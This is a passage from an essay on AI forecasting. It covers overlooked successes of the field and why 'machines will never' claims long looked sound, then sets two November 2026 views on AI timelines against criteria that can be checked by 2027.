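Accounts of AI's failures tend to leave out its successes. In the survey that damaged British AI, Lighthill also noted good progress in recognising printed characters. Post offices and banks came to depend on this technology, but it is rarely described as an AI success. Companies also went on using expert-system rules inside ordinary software, which is far less well known than the decline of the expert-system market.

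A forecast with a date visibly fails if the date passes without the predicted advance. A claim that machines will never do something can be refuted only when a machine does it, which may be long after the sceptic has died. Such claims therefore looked sound for most of the field's history, and a 1990 count of failed predictions would have favoured the sceptics much more than a count made today.

### Two statements from November 2026

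On 10 November 2026 two groups published views that later readers can check against events. The AI Futures Project, whose members had written the scenario *AI 2027*, moved its forecasts earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All the update's authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless development is deliberately and substantially slowed. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one laboratory's research. This is stronger evidence than Simon's because it concerns work that AI is already doing, but the forecast depends on the speed-up continuing and spreading to other kinds of work.

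Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan take a more cautious position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. But they argue that how fast AI affects society will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on the models' abilities. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable results and on open-ended tasks. Unlike Bar-Hillel, they have not named anything that machines will never do. The chasm will have narrowed if models meet Epoch's employee standard on most of its research tasks by the end of 2027. If models still fail nearly all of those tasks by then, the AI Futures Project's forecast will have been too early.
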